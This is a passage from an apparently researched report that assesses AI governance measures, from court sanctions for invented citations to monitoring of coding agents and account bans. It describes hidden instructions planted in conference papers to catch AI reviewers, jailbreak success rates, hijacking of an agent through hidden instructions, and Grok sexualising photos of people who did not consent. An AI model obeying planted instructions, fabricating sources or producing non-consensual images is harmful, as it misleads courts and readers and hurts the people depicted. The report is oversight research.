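The second reading seems closer to the truth, though the pilot contributed more than the earlier documents. The trial on real applications revealed the new bias, and it was useful only because the city had decided to measure bias during the trial and was prepared to cancel. The earlier documents may have helped by defining what the city would count as unfair, which made the bad result hard to dismiss. In Ontario, by contrast, the ministry took no further action on a test report that described its own weakness, while in New York an employer may publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool.

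Even so, cancelling the model may not have reduced unfairness. Caseworkers kept choosing which applications to investigate, and they can be biased too. If they wrongly suspect migrants more often than Smart Check would have wrongly suspected women and Dutch nationals, some people are worse off without the model. Whether the city was right to drop it depends on that comparison and on whether cities should try to predict fraud among welfare applicants at all.

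Amsterdam's politicians also had unusual reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. A council elsewhere with the same pilot results might have adjusted the model again and launched it.

### The missing link to harm

None of these studies or audits links impact assessments to less harm. They show how many documents exist and what is wrong with them, and the Amsterdam case shows that testing can stop a doubtful project. Nobody has compared wrongful refusals, complaints or successful appeals between systems that had an assessment and similar systems that didn't. Such a comparison would be open to selection bias, since careful departments probably run better systems anyway.

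Canada's scoring offers a possible way round this. A system that scores 50 per cent and one that scores 51 are about equally risky, but only the second needs a human decision, staff courses and approval from the head of the department. If systems just above the line had clearly fewer successful appeals against them than systems just below it, the extra duties would be a likely reason. This comparison would test the effect of the duties that follow from the assessment, not the effect of filling it in, and the first is probably more useful to know.

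Only a handful of the 22 published assessments would fall near the threshold, far too few for a reliable answer. Departments can also see how the points work, so a team that scores 51 per cent has a strong incentive to change its answers. Researchers could check the published forms for this. If many more systems scored just under the threshold than just over it, teams were probably adjusting their answers, and the comparison would be invalid. For a firmer result, a government could randomly choose half of its new projects, have an independent team repeat their assessments with the power to delay the launch, and count the wrongful decisions in both halves two years later.

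## Field studies of usage policies in publishing, courts and peer review

A usage policy works only if many people follow it, usually without supervision. Researchers, judges and conference organisers can check scientific papers, court filings and peer reviews for breaches directly, rather than relying on what people report, as surveys of workplace rule-breaking do.

### Journals that ask authors to disclose AI use

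Most leading journals let authors use AI for writing as long as they disclose it. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 highly ranked journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy on the subject. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

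He and Bu then estimated how much AI text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They made no attempt to judge individual papers. Language models overuse certain words, so the frequency of those words in a large group of abstracts indicates roughly what share of the text came from AI. Suppose "pivotal" appears in 1 per cent of abstracts by people and 9 per cent of abstracts by AI. If it appears in 3 per cent of this month's abstracts, the AI share a satisfies

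(1 − a) × 1% + a × 9% = 3%

which gives a = 25 per cent. He and Bu used all the adjectives at once and chose the share that best fitted their frequencies. Three other methods, including a commercial detector, showed similar trends. None of them can distinguish a paper that AI drafted from one that it polished, and formulaic or non-native English may look like AI text.

The AI share rose in both groups of journals. If the published figures are natural logarithms, it grew by an average of about 4 per cent a month in journals with a policy and 6 per cent in journals without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.72). The test is less powerful than five million papers would suggest, because it compares only about 30 monthly growth figures per group. Over a year, the two rates would compound to increases of roughly 66 and 103 per cent, so the study doesn't rule out a useful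 slowdown. But when He and Bu split the papers by field, country and open access, journals with a policy had slower growth in five subgroups and faster growth in three, which looks more like noise than an effect.

A more basic problem is that nearly all of the policies permit AI writing, so continued growth doesn't show that authors ignored the rules, despite the paper's title. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they counted a journal that adopted one in late 2024 as having had it throughout. And authors often choose a journal after writing the paper, or send a rejected paper to another journal, so they may learn of a journal's policy too late for it to affect the writing.

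Disclosure is a fairer test, since most of the policies ask for it. In a sample of 75,172 full papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI help with writing, or about one in a thousand. The rate rose to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but the estimated AI share was then roughly 17 per cent, about 40 times as high. Some of this gap has innocent explanations. Not every journal requires disclosure, some collect it in a cover letter that readers never see, and an author may reasonably think that correcting grammar doesn't count. Yet even if nine-tenths of the AI use needed no public disclosure, authors would have disclosed only about a quarter of the rest.

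Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures were in journals with a policy. About 70 per cent of the journals had one, so this is roughly the share to expect if policies made no difference, assuming that journals with and without a policy publish similar numbers of papers. A better test would compare disclosure rates before and after the change at journals that introduced a disclosure rule during 2025 with rates over the same period at journals that kept their policies the same.

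Authors have little reason to disclose AI use. He and Bu suggest that authors fear harsher reviews if they admit it, while an author who stays silent runs almost no risk. According to the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, one of the two journals that allow AI without disclosure, its editors don't ask about AI because they can't screen for it consistently.

Invented references are easier to prove than undisclosed AI writing. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 56,000 published papers, of which 1.07 per cent contained invalid citations, with an increase of 81 per cent in 2025. Some of these will be ordinary mistakes. Glynn (2025), in *Guarding against artificial intelligence–hallucinated citations*, points out that proving a source doesn't exist can also take a long time. Glynn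 proposes that authors deposit the full text of everything they cite, an idea that draws on how a New York court dealt with the same problem.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* used ChatGPT to help oppose the airline's request to dismiss their client's case. They didn't realise that it could invent cases, and they didn't check. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that nine of the cases they cited were fictitious. Neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find them, so the court ordered the two lawyers to supply the full texts. They could produce only excerpts, which ChatGPT had also invented and which cited more non-existent cases. The court penalised the two lawyers for failing to check the cases and for trying to hide where they had come from.

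The court did not need an AI policy to do this, because Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires anyone who signs a filing to first make a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts behind it. Judges can respond to a breach with a reprimand, a fine, compulsory training or a referral to disciplinary authorities.

Damien Charlotin, a law lecturer in Paris, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI. It covers lawyers, people who represent themselves and a few judges. Readers can follow its growth through The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), a copy of the database from May 2026, and Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

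| Time of count | Cases worldwide | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 129 | The Decoder |
| End of December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 | Charlotin |
| October 2026 | 2,203 | Demir |

The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that the court did not mention. Some of its growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin added later. It listed 712 cases at the end of 2025, but of the 2,203 it lists now, 939 date from before 2026 and 1,264 from 2026. The pace has still quickened. Even if all 939 earlier cases had come from 2025, that year would have averaged 78 a month, compared with more than 120 a month in 2026.

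### Rising use as an explanation

These counts could rise even if the rules were working. For example, if AI-assisted filings tripled and cases of detected fabrication doubled, the rate per AI-assisted filing would fall by a third. Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the overall rate is unknown, although there is partial evidence.

Vaquill AI, a legal software company, counts the American cases in the database that involve a lawyer in its *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026): 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The number rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025. Rodriguez cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI at work. Growth in the number of users could explain the whole rise only if fewer than 4 per cent of lawyers used it in 2024, which is hard to believe. The same lawyers may also now use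 AI for far more of their filings, and judges and opponents have learned to look for invented cases.

The tools' error rates have also changed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent were invented or mismatched in the early models and 1.23 per cent in the best model from 2024, but the rate rose again to 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors were independent, a filing with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one bad citation with the best 2024 model and a 74 per cent chance with GPT-5.1.

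Filings now contain more citations that could be wrong. *The New Pro Se* (2026) studied federal complaints by people who represent themselves. Among those not written on a standard form, the median was 3.98 legal citations per 1,000 words before ChatGPT and 6.01 in later complaints that showed signs of AI writing. More AI use, more citations per document and models of uneven quality could account for much of the growth in cases, even if each user were as careful as before. The growth therefore doesn't prove that people have become more careless, but it does show that existing rules haven't stopped it.

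### Sanctions and certification orders

In the Rule 11 cases that Rodriguez reviewed, fines for individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and judges disagreed about whether to punish lawyers who hadn't meant to mislead anyone. Rodriguez argues that the sanctions have failed to deter, and Liu and colleagues quote judges who raised penalties for that reason. They may be right, but there might have been even more cases without sanctions, and nobody appears to have measured how many the sanctions prevented.

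The likely penalty depends heavily on who breaks the rule. The 50 newest entries in Charlotin's copy of the database from May 2026 include 18 that involve lawyers and 28 that involve people representing themselves. Half of the lawyers' entries list a monetary penalty, from $1,000 to $17,200. None of the self-represented people's entries do, though 16 list a warning. This leniency is understandable, since many of these people don't know that AI invents cases and can't afford a commercial legal database, but it also makes fines unlikely to deter them.

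Courts have ordered some lawyers to pay much more. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes an order to pay more than $55,000 in opponents' fees and a referral to the Alabama State Bar. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction and later ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

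A typical fine outweighs the time saved only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. A lawyer who skips three hours of checking at $300 an hour saves $900. With a 10 per cent chance of a $2,500 fine, the expected fine is $250. The harm from embarrassment and lost clients may be far greater. But a lawyer who believes the citations are real, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, won't make this calculation, so penalties can influence such lawyers only by making checking a habit.

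Some judges therefore try to get litigants to check their citations before filing. Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* gives the example of José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania. He requires litigants to identify the parts of a document that AI wrote, name the tool, and certify that they have checked every citation.

No study seems to have tested whether such orders work, although one could. Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, and only some judges have issued an order, so researchers could compare the share of invented citations in filings before judges with and without one. They would have to check the citations themselves, because judges who issue an order probably also look harder for violations. Statewide rules would allow comparisons over time. According to Demir, the State Bar of California and Texas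 have both proposed rules on verifying citations.

### Law firms that already had a policy

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, apologised to a New York bankruptcy court in April 2026 for a filing with invented citations. The opposing law firm had found the errors. In its letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, Sullivan & Cromwell said that it had comprehensive AI policies and training requirements, and that its staff had not followed the policies. Mukunda (2026) notes in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a second review inside the firm also missed the errors.

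*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case, shows in more detail how a policy can fail. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm Richards, Layton & Finger required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the firm's AI subcommittee. He used an AI search tool that the firm was still testing, left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. When the other side reported invented quotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

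The judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm because of its policy and training, although these had not kept the brief out of court. She did not order him to take an AI ethics course because he had already completed several and helped run the firm's own training. A firm that expects this treatment has a reason to adopt a policy whether or not anyone follows it, but if courts gave no credit for safeguards, firms would have less reason to pay for them.

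Like IBM's sample of breached companies, these cases include only failures, so they can't show how often policies work. If a policy leads a lawyer to catch an invented citation before filing, the court never learns of the mistake.

The Delaware brief also shows why confirming that a case exists isn't enough. In 933 of the 2,203 cases that Demir cites, someone cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. To notice this, a reviewer has to read the decision. Software can help. Liu and colleagues found that a checking system built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, caught 84 per cent of the errors in their test, but their combined accuracy score implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Newer models may do better.

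### Conferences that set traps for reviewers

Large machine-learning conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, often as a condition of submitting their own. Some reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot and submit its output as their review.

For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had one policy that banned AI in reviewing and another that let reviewers use it to understand the paper and polish their text. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that reviewers who broke the AI rules could have all their own submissions rejected.

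*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught offenders. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added an instruction to the file, invisible to human readers, telling any AI model to include both in its review. The odds of a reviewer using both phrases by coincidence were below one in ten billion. Someone also checked each flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer was pointing out the hidden text. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

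The organisers found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use it. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers by these reviewers, about 2 per cent of all submissions. They also removed from the pool 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of their reviews. The rejections probably punished some innocent people, because co-authors had their papers rejected too.

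The 1 per cent is a minimum because some AI models ignored the hidden instruction, and a reviewer could remove it or rewrite the AI's text. The total also includes reviews under the permissive policy, so the share of offending reviews under the ban must be higher. Hundreds of reviewers were caught even though, according to Agarwal and colleagues, the trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period. If the number falls next year, it will be hard to tell whether reviewers have become more honest or better at removing hidden text.

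The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid instructions in papers in 2026, but had more problems. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. One such phrase alone is much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. One reviewer, Sören Auer, saw the hidden text when he converted a file, assumed the authors were cheating, and at first rejected their paper. He also objects that setting traps treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort, replies that researchers overwhelmingly supported it because they were tired of careless AI reviews.

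The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was more cautious when people complained about AI text in submissions to its 2026 meeting. Its rules allowed the use of AI if it was disclosed. ICLR announced that it would use detection software only to select papers and reviews for closer inspection, and would act only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. This protects innocent people better than relying on a detector score alone, but it takes more work and misses fluent, accurate AI text.

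### A new ban on AI-written papers

NeurIPS went further with position papers, which argue for a view and don't have to report new experiments. For 2026, it required authors to write these papers substantially themselves, limit AI to light editing, and confirm that they had done so. NeurIPS (2026) then ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on the submissions. The conference rejected 178 papers (18.4 per cent) and said it would reject another 123 unless their authors provided evidence of their own work, such as a version history.

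The organisers tested the detector before relying on it. It flagged none of 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before the release of ChatGPT. That result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 2 per cent, or up to 18 wrongly flagged papers among 969 submissions. The organisers then chose stricter settings to reduce that risk. The detector also correctly separated permitted from forbidden uses of AI in samples from ten papers, but that is a small test for decisions about people's publications. In 22 cases the detector flagged only part of the text, but at least half, and the organisers rejected the paper because its authors had denied using AI or had made no declaration.

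The detector results from two years also give a rough indication of whether the ban on AI-written papers worked. The comparison below is with the datasets and evaluations track, which had no such ban.

| Papers with at least 90 per cent of their text flagged | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Position papers, banned from 2026 | 11.9% | 42.7% |
| Datasets and evaluations | 0.8% | 9.3% |

The share of heavily flagged papers rose by 31 percentage points under the ban and by 8.5 points in the other track. These are rates, so a larger number of submissions can't explain the increase. In relative terms, however, the share grew more in the other track, almost twelvefold compared with 3.6-fold under the ban. The tracks started from such different levels that one can't tell whether the ban slowed AI writing. The ban clearly did not stop it, even though authors had to confirm that they had complied.

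### Detection, penalties and honest alternatives

Publishing, courts and peer review differ in how easily someone can prove a breach, what happens next, and what people who want AI help can do without breaking a rule.

| Setting | Who can prove a breach | Penalty after detection | Honest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journals that require disclosure | Usually nobody, for a single paper | Uncertain | Disclose, and risk a harsher review |
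| Courts | The opponent or the judge, by looking up the case | Anything from a warning to suspension | Use AI and read every case it cites |
| ICML reviewers | The organisers, if the reviewer pastes AI text | Loss of the review, and usually of the reviewer's own paper | Choose the permissive policy |

ICML detected breaches in only about 1 per cent of reviews, while journal authors disclosed AI use at a fortieth of its estimated rate. This contrast does not show that strict enforcement kept breaches low at ICML, because the ICML figure counts only breaches that the trap caught, and the journal figure comes from a statistical estimate that includes permitted uses. If ICML had relied on reviewers to report themselves, it might have found almost no breaches.

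The court cases also suggest that detection and punishment are not enough. Opposing lawyers gain from exposing an invented case, and judges can punish it, yet invented cases keep appearing in filings. Many offenders didn't know that the citations were false, and checking them takes time. Specialist tools don't remove the need to check, since commercial legal research tools gave invented or false answers to 17 to 33 per cent of questions in an evaluation that Demir cites.

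In an experiment in its main track, NeurIPS randomly decides for each paper whether a participating reviewer works without AI, with an approved AI assistant, or with the assistant and more detailed guidance. If the organisers also check each group for unauthorised AI use, they could learn whether providing an approved assistant reduces rule-breaking. The ICML results can't show this because reviewers had a say in which policy applied to them.

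Most employers, like the journals, can rarely prove that a particular paragraph came from a chatbot, so a rule against undisclosed AI writing depends almost entirely on voluntary compliance. A rule that staff must open every source they cite is easier to enforce, because a manager can pick three citations and ask the employee what is in those sources.

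## Operating records: how often reviewers overrule AI and providers block misuse

Many organisations record each time staff overrule an AI recommendation or a provider closes an account. These records cover real decisions, sometimes over several years, rather than the artificial tasks used in most experiments, but they rarely show which decisions were right.

### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

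When somebody reports that a child in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, may be neglected, county staff decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that uses county records to predict, among other things, whether a court will remove the child from home within two years. It shows a score from 1 to 20. Investigation is the default for the highest scores, and a supervisor who decides against it must document the reasons.

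Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found that supervisors overruled this default for 21 per cent of the children it covered. They also compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy under which the county would investigate all children who scored 15 or more and no others.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
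|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, 2015–2016 | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Tool alone, 2016–2018 (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–2018 | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |

Judging from the published totals, staff departed from the hypothetical policy for about 36 per cent of the children. Staff were not always overruling the tool deliberately, because scores from 10 to 14 came with no clear recommendation and staff sometimes saw the wrong score because of a technical fault. Together, the departures reduced the racial gap by more than half.

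Staff told the researchers that the tool did not factor in the allegation and gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. In one case the tool gave the highest possible score to a family whose child was already in custody. The caseworker wanted to drop the report because an investigation would have achieved nothing.

It is less clear whether staff made fewer errors than the tool would have. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if a court removed the child within two years or somebody reported the family again within two months. By that standard, staff were right 46.5 per cent of the time and the tool would have been right 51 per cent of the time. Staff considered these outcomes poor measures of abuse, since a second report may come from a feuding ex-partner. An investigation can also lead to a removal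 that would not otherwise have happened.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the comparison with the tool alone is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide by itself. They compared almost 80,000 reports from before and after the county introduced it. The racial gap in investigations, originally 11 points, shrank by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, roughly half. Needless investigations and missed cases, as judged by later removals, became rarer among both Black and white children.

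Most of the change came from the highest-risk reports, where investigation is the default. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* found that the investigation gap for these reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points. This suggests that the tool helped partly by limiting staff discretion. Both this and the seemingly contradictory finding by Cheng and colleagues can be true, because the gap was smaller with staff and the tool together than it had been with staff alone or would have been with the tool alone.

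Two of the three researchers behind the newer study helped develop the tool. The study's estimate for investigations assumes that nothing else changed the gap at the same time. The researchers could check the estimate for removals better, because state law requires the county to investigate certain allegations of abuse whatever the score. They used these reports as a comparison group and found a similar result.

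The technical fault provides the best evidence that staff overruled the tool in the right cases. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite earlier research in which staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that staff were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, so they were evidently using other information.

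This result is much better than in the mammogram experiment, where reviewers accepted most of the wrong suggestions. The county's procedure may explain some of the difference. Caseworkers gathered information and made their own recommendation before running the tool, a supervisor then reviewed the case, and colleagues discussed doubtful reports with each other. Green and Banks recommend roughly this approach, but its effect here is unknown because no office without these practices had the same fault for comparison.

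### Coding agents and near-automatic approval

Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, are at the other extreme. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally set its agent Claude Code to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

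Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests to run commands but reject 39 per cent of the whole plans it presents. This may be because a plan arrives once, in plain language, while requests to run commands arrive dozens of times a day.

Most commands are harmless, so 97 per cent could be the right approval rate. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of these commands. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

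Human approval would have added very little to the automatic check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16. The testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own files, so they may have been less careful. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands that the automatic check would have blocked.

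Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. Few other operating records come this close to measuring outcomes. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic benefits when customers can leave an agent running for hours. In August 2026 it made the automatic check the default for most individual and team customers, but it still recommends that people review risky changes to important systems themselves.

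### How to read an overruling rate

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 30 are dangerous. Three reviewers could produce these results:

| Reviewer | Commands rejected | Dangerous ones caught | Harmless ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every command and recognises every danger | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects 3 per cent at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 |
| Rejects 39 per cent at random | 390 | about 12 | about 378 |

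The first two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one is perfect and the other nearly useless. The third looks the most independent but misses more than half of the dangerous commands and makes the agent almost unusable. A high overruling rate can also mean that the AI performs poorly, or that reviewers reject an agent's plans because they have changed their minds or thought of something better.

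The rate also depends on which decisions reach a reviewer. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off. The 97 per cent figure does not cover the commands in those sessions.

An office-wide average can also hide large differences between reviewers. In Allegheny County, senior staff chose to investigate more often than junior staff when the reports had the same characteristics and scores. Either one group made more mistakes or the two applied different standards.

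To use its override log as evidence, an employer needs to know which overrulings were correct. It could plant errors, as Anthropic did, or ask a second reviewer to judge a random sample of accepted and overruled cases without seeing the first decision. The sample has to include accepted cases because they contain the errors the first reviewer missed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

Chatbot providers keep similar records of the users they stop. OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026 covers two political influence campaigns. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a group of invented journalists linked to Iran and a Russian group that ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian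 ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far a campaign has spread. It put the Russian campaign in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. It put a Chinese campaign about American technology policy in Category 1, according to OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026).

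The scale comes closer to measuring outcomes than a count of accounts does, but it rates the whole campaign, not the AI's contribution. The Russian operators, for example, mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, while much of the published research came from local employees who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Losing their ChatGPT accounts may have slowed the operators' internal reports more than their propaganda.

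The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of offenders. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a single campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which others could use to train a competing model. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that the campaign involved more than 15,000 accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, almost three months before the announcement.

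OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company has disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That is about two a month on a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the total probably reflects how many investigations OpenAI's staff can finish and publish.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they "aren't typical misuse". The cases can help other companies recognise new tactics, but readers can't use them to estimate how common any kind of misuse is.

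### Bans without a total of attempts

Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. The table combines figures from Anthropic (2026) and two earlier updates, one from February (Anthropic, 2025) and one from August (Anthropic, 2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
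| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Bans fell by more than a third and then doubled. Misuse may have fallen and risen too, but Anthropic also gained users and changed its detection methods over these 18 months. The reasons for a ban may also have changed. The first two updates mention only breaches of the usage policy, while the third also lists breaches of the terms of service and the use of Claude from unsupported countries. The 1.45 million may therefore include people who were banned only for using Claude from an unsupported country.

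Anthropic reversed about 3 per cent of the bans that users appealed in the latest period. Like the other overruling rates, this could mean that nearly all the bans were right, or that whoever handles the appeals rarely disagrees with the original decision. Fewer than 4 per cent of banned accounts led to an appeal. Some of the others belonged to fraudsters who knew they had been caught, and some perhaps to innocent people who moved to another chatbot.

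Even if every ban were correct, the number of bans would not show how much misuse the company prevented. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 fraudsters. That is 80 per cent of them if 1,250 used the service, but only 2 per cent if 50,000 did. The number of bans is therefore a process measure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-assisted crimes such as fraud and blackmail remain limited.

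A provider could estimate the total amount of misuse, including what it fails to detect, by having trained staff read a random sample of conversations with names removed. If they found 40 attempts at fraud among 200,000 conversations, and the automatic system had flagged ten, the system would be catching about a quarter. Repeating this every six months would show whether misuse or detection had changed. Users may reasonably object to strangers reading their conversations, although companies already do this to investigate suspected abuse.

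Such a sample still wouldn't show what people did after a ban. The Russian operators had used software to hide their location because OpenAI doesn't offer its service in Russia, and people who can do that can also open new accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work. A ban at one company may only send them to another, and no company can ban people from a model they run on their own computers.

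### Filters and persistent attackers

Providers also use filters that block harmful requests or answers automatically. The number of blocked requests can make a filter look better than it is, because an attacker can try again. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, attackers who had ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models about half the time. If the attempts were independent, this would correspond to a success rate of only about 7 per cent per attempt:

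1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.52

A provider could truthfully announce that it blocks 93 per cent of attacks while half of all persistent attackers succeed.

Newer safeguards do better on some tests. In a 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its coding agent through hidden instructions succeeded when the agent ran with the automatic check. The evaluators had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks adapted to newer models may succeed more often. The test covered outsiders trying to take over someone else's agent, so it doesn't show how well filters stop users who make harmful requests themselves.

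### The restrictions on Grok

Independent groups collected evidence both before and after one provider introduced restrictions. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

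These estimates equal roughly 270,000 and 200,000 images a day. The difference is unsurprising because the two organisations used different periods and definitions. The campaign group did not examine users' requests, so its total may include pictures of people who had agreed or were already wearing very little in the original photograph.

On 9 January, X limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters tested Grok in the second half of January with photographs of themselves and colleagues. Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualised images than before, but the chatbot still sexualised most of the photographs the reporters submitted, even after they had warned it that the person did not consent.

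The restrictions probably reduced the number of public images, because the surge subsided soon afterwards and trends seldom fade that quickly on their own. However, public outrage and threats from regulators came in the same days and may have deterred some users. The paywall and the ban on edits were also introduced so close together that it is hard to tell which had more effect.

The total number of images is harder to judge because outsiders can't count those generated in private. The estimates from before the restrictions count public posts, while the Reuters tests measured how often Grok complied with a determined user in private. Some of the activity may have moved from public posts to private use. Fewer public posts is an improvement for the people in the photographs, but someone can still send a privately generated image to a victim's classmates or employer.

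Tests like those by Reuters could also help regulators enforce the EU's ban on nudifier applications, which applies from 2 December 2026. A regulator could submit the same requests every month and publish the share that Grok and its competitors refuse.

### A staged release in Utah

X offered its image feature to a huge number of people and restricted it after the harm had occurred. A staged release instead starts with few users and close supervision, which loosens as evidence accumulates.

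On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI application from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The application can choose only from a short list of creams and similar products for the skin.

| Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|
| 1–100 | Every prescription, before the patient gets it |
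| 101–500 | Every decision, afterwards |
| From 501 | A sample each week |

A physician can prevent harm in the first stage but only limit it in the second, for example by telling a patient to stop using a cream. In the third, most errors will go unnoticed unless a patient complains. Suppose the application writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 and recognises every error among them. The physician would take about five weeks on average to find the first error, and by then about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription.

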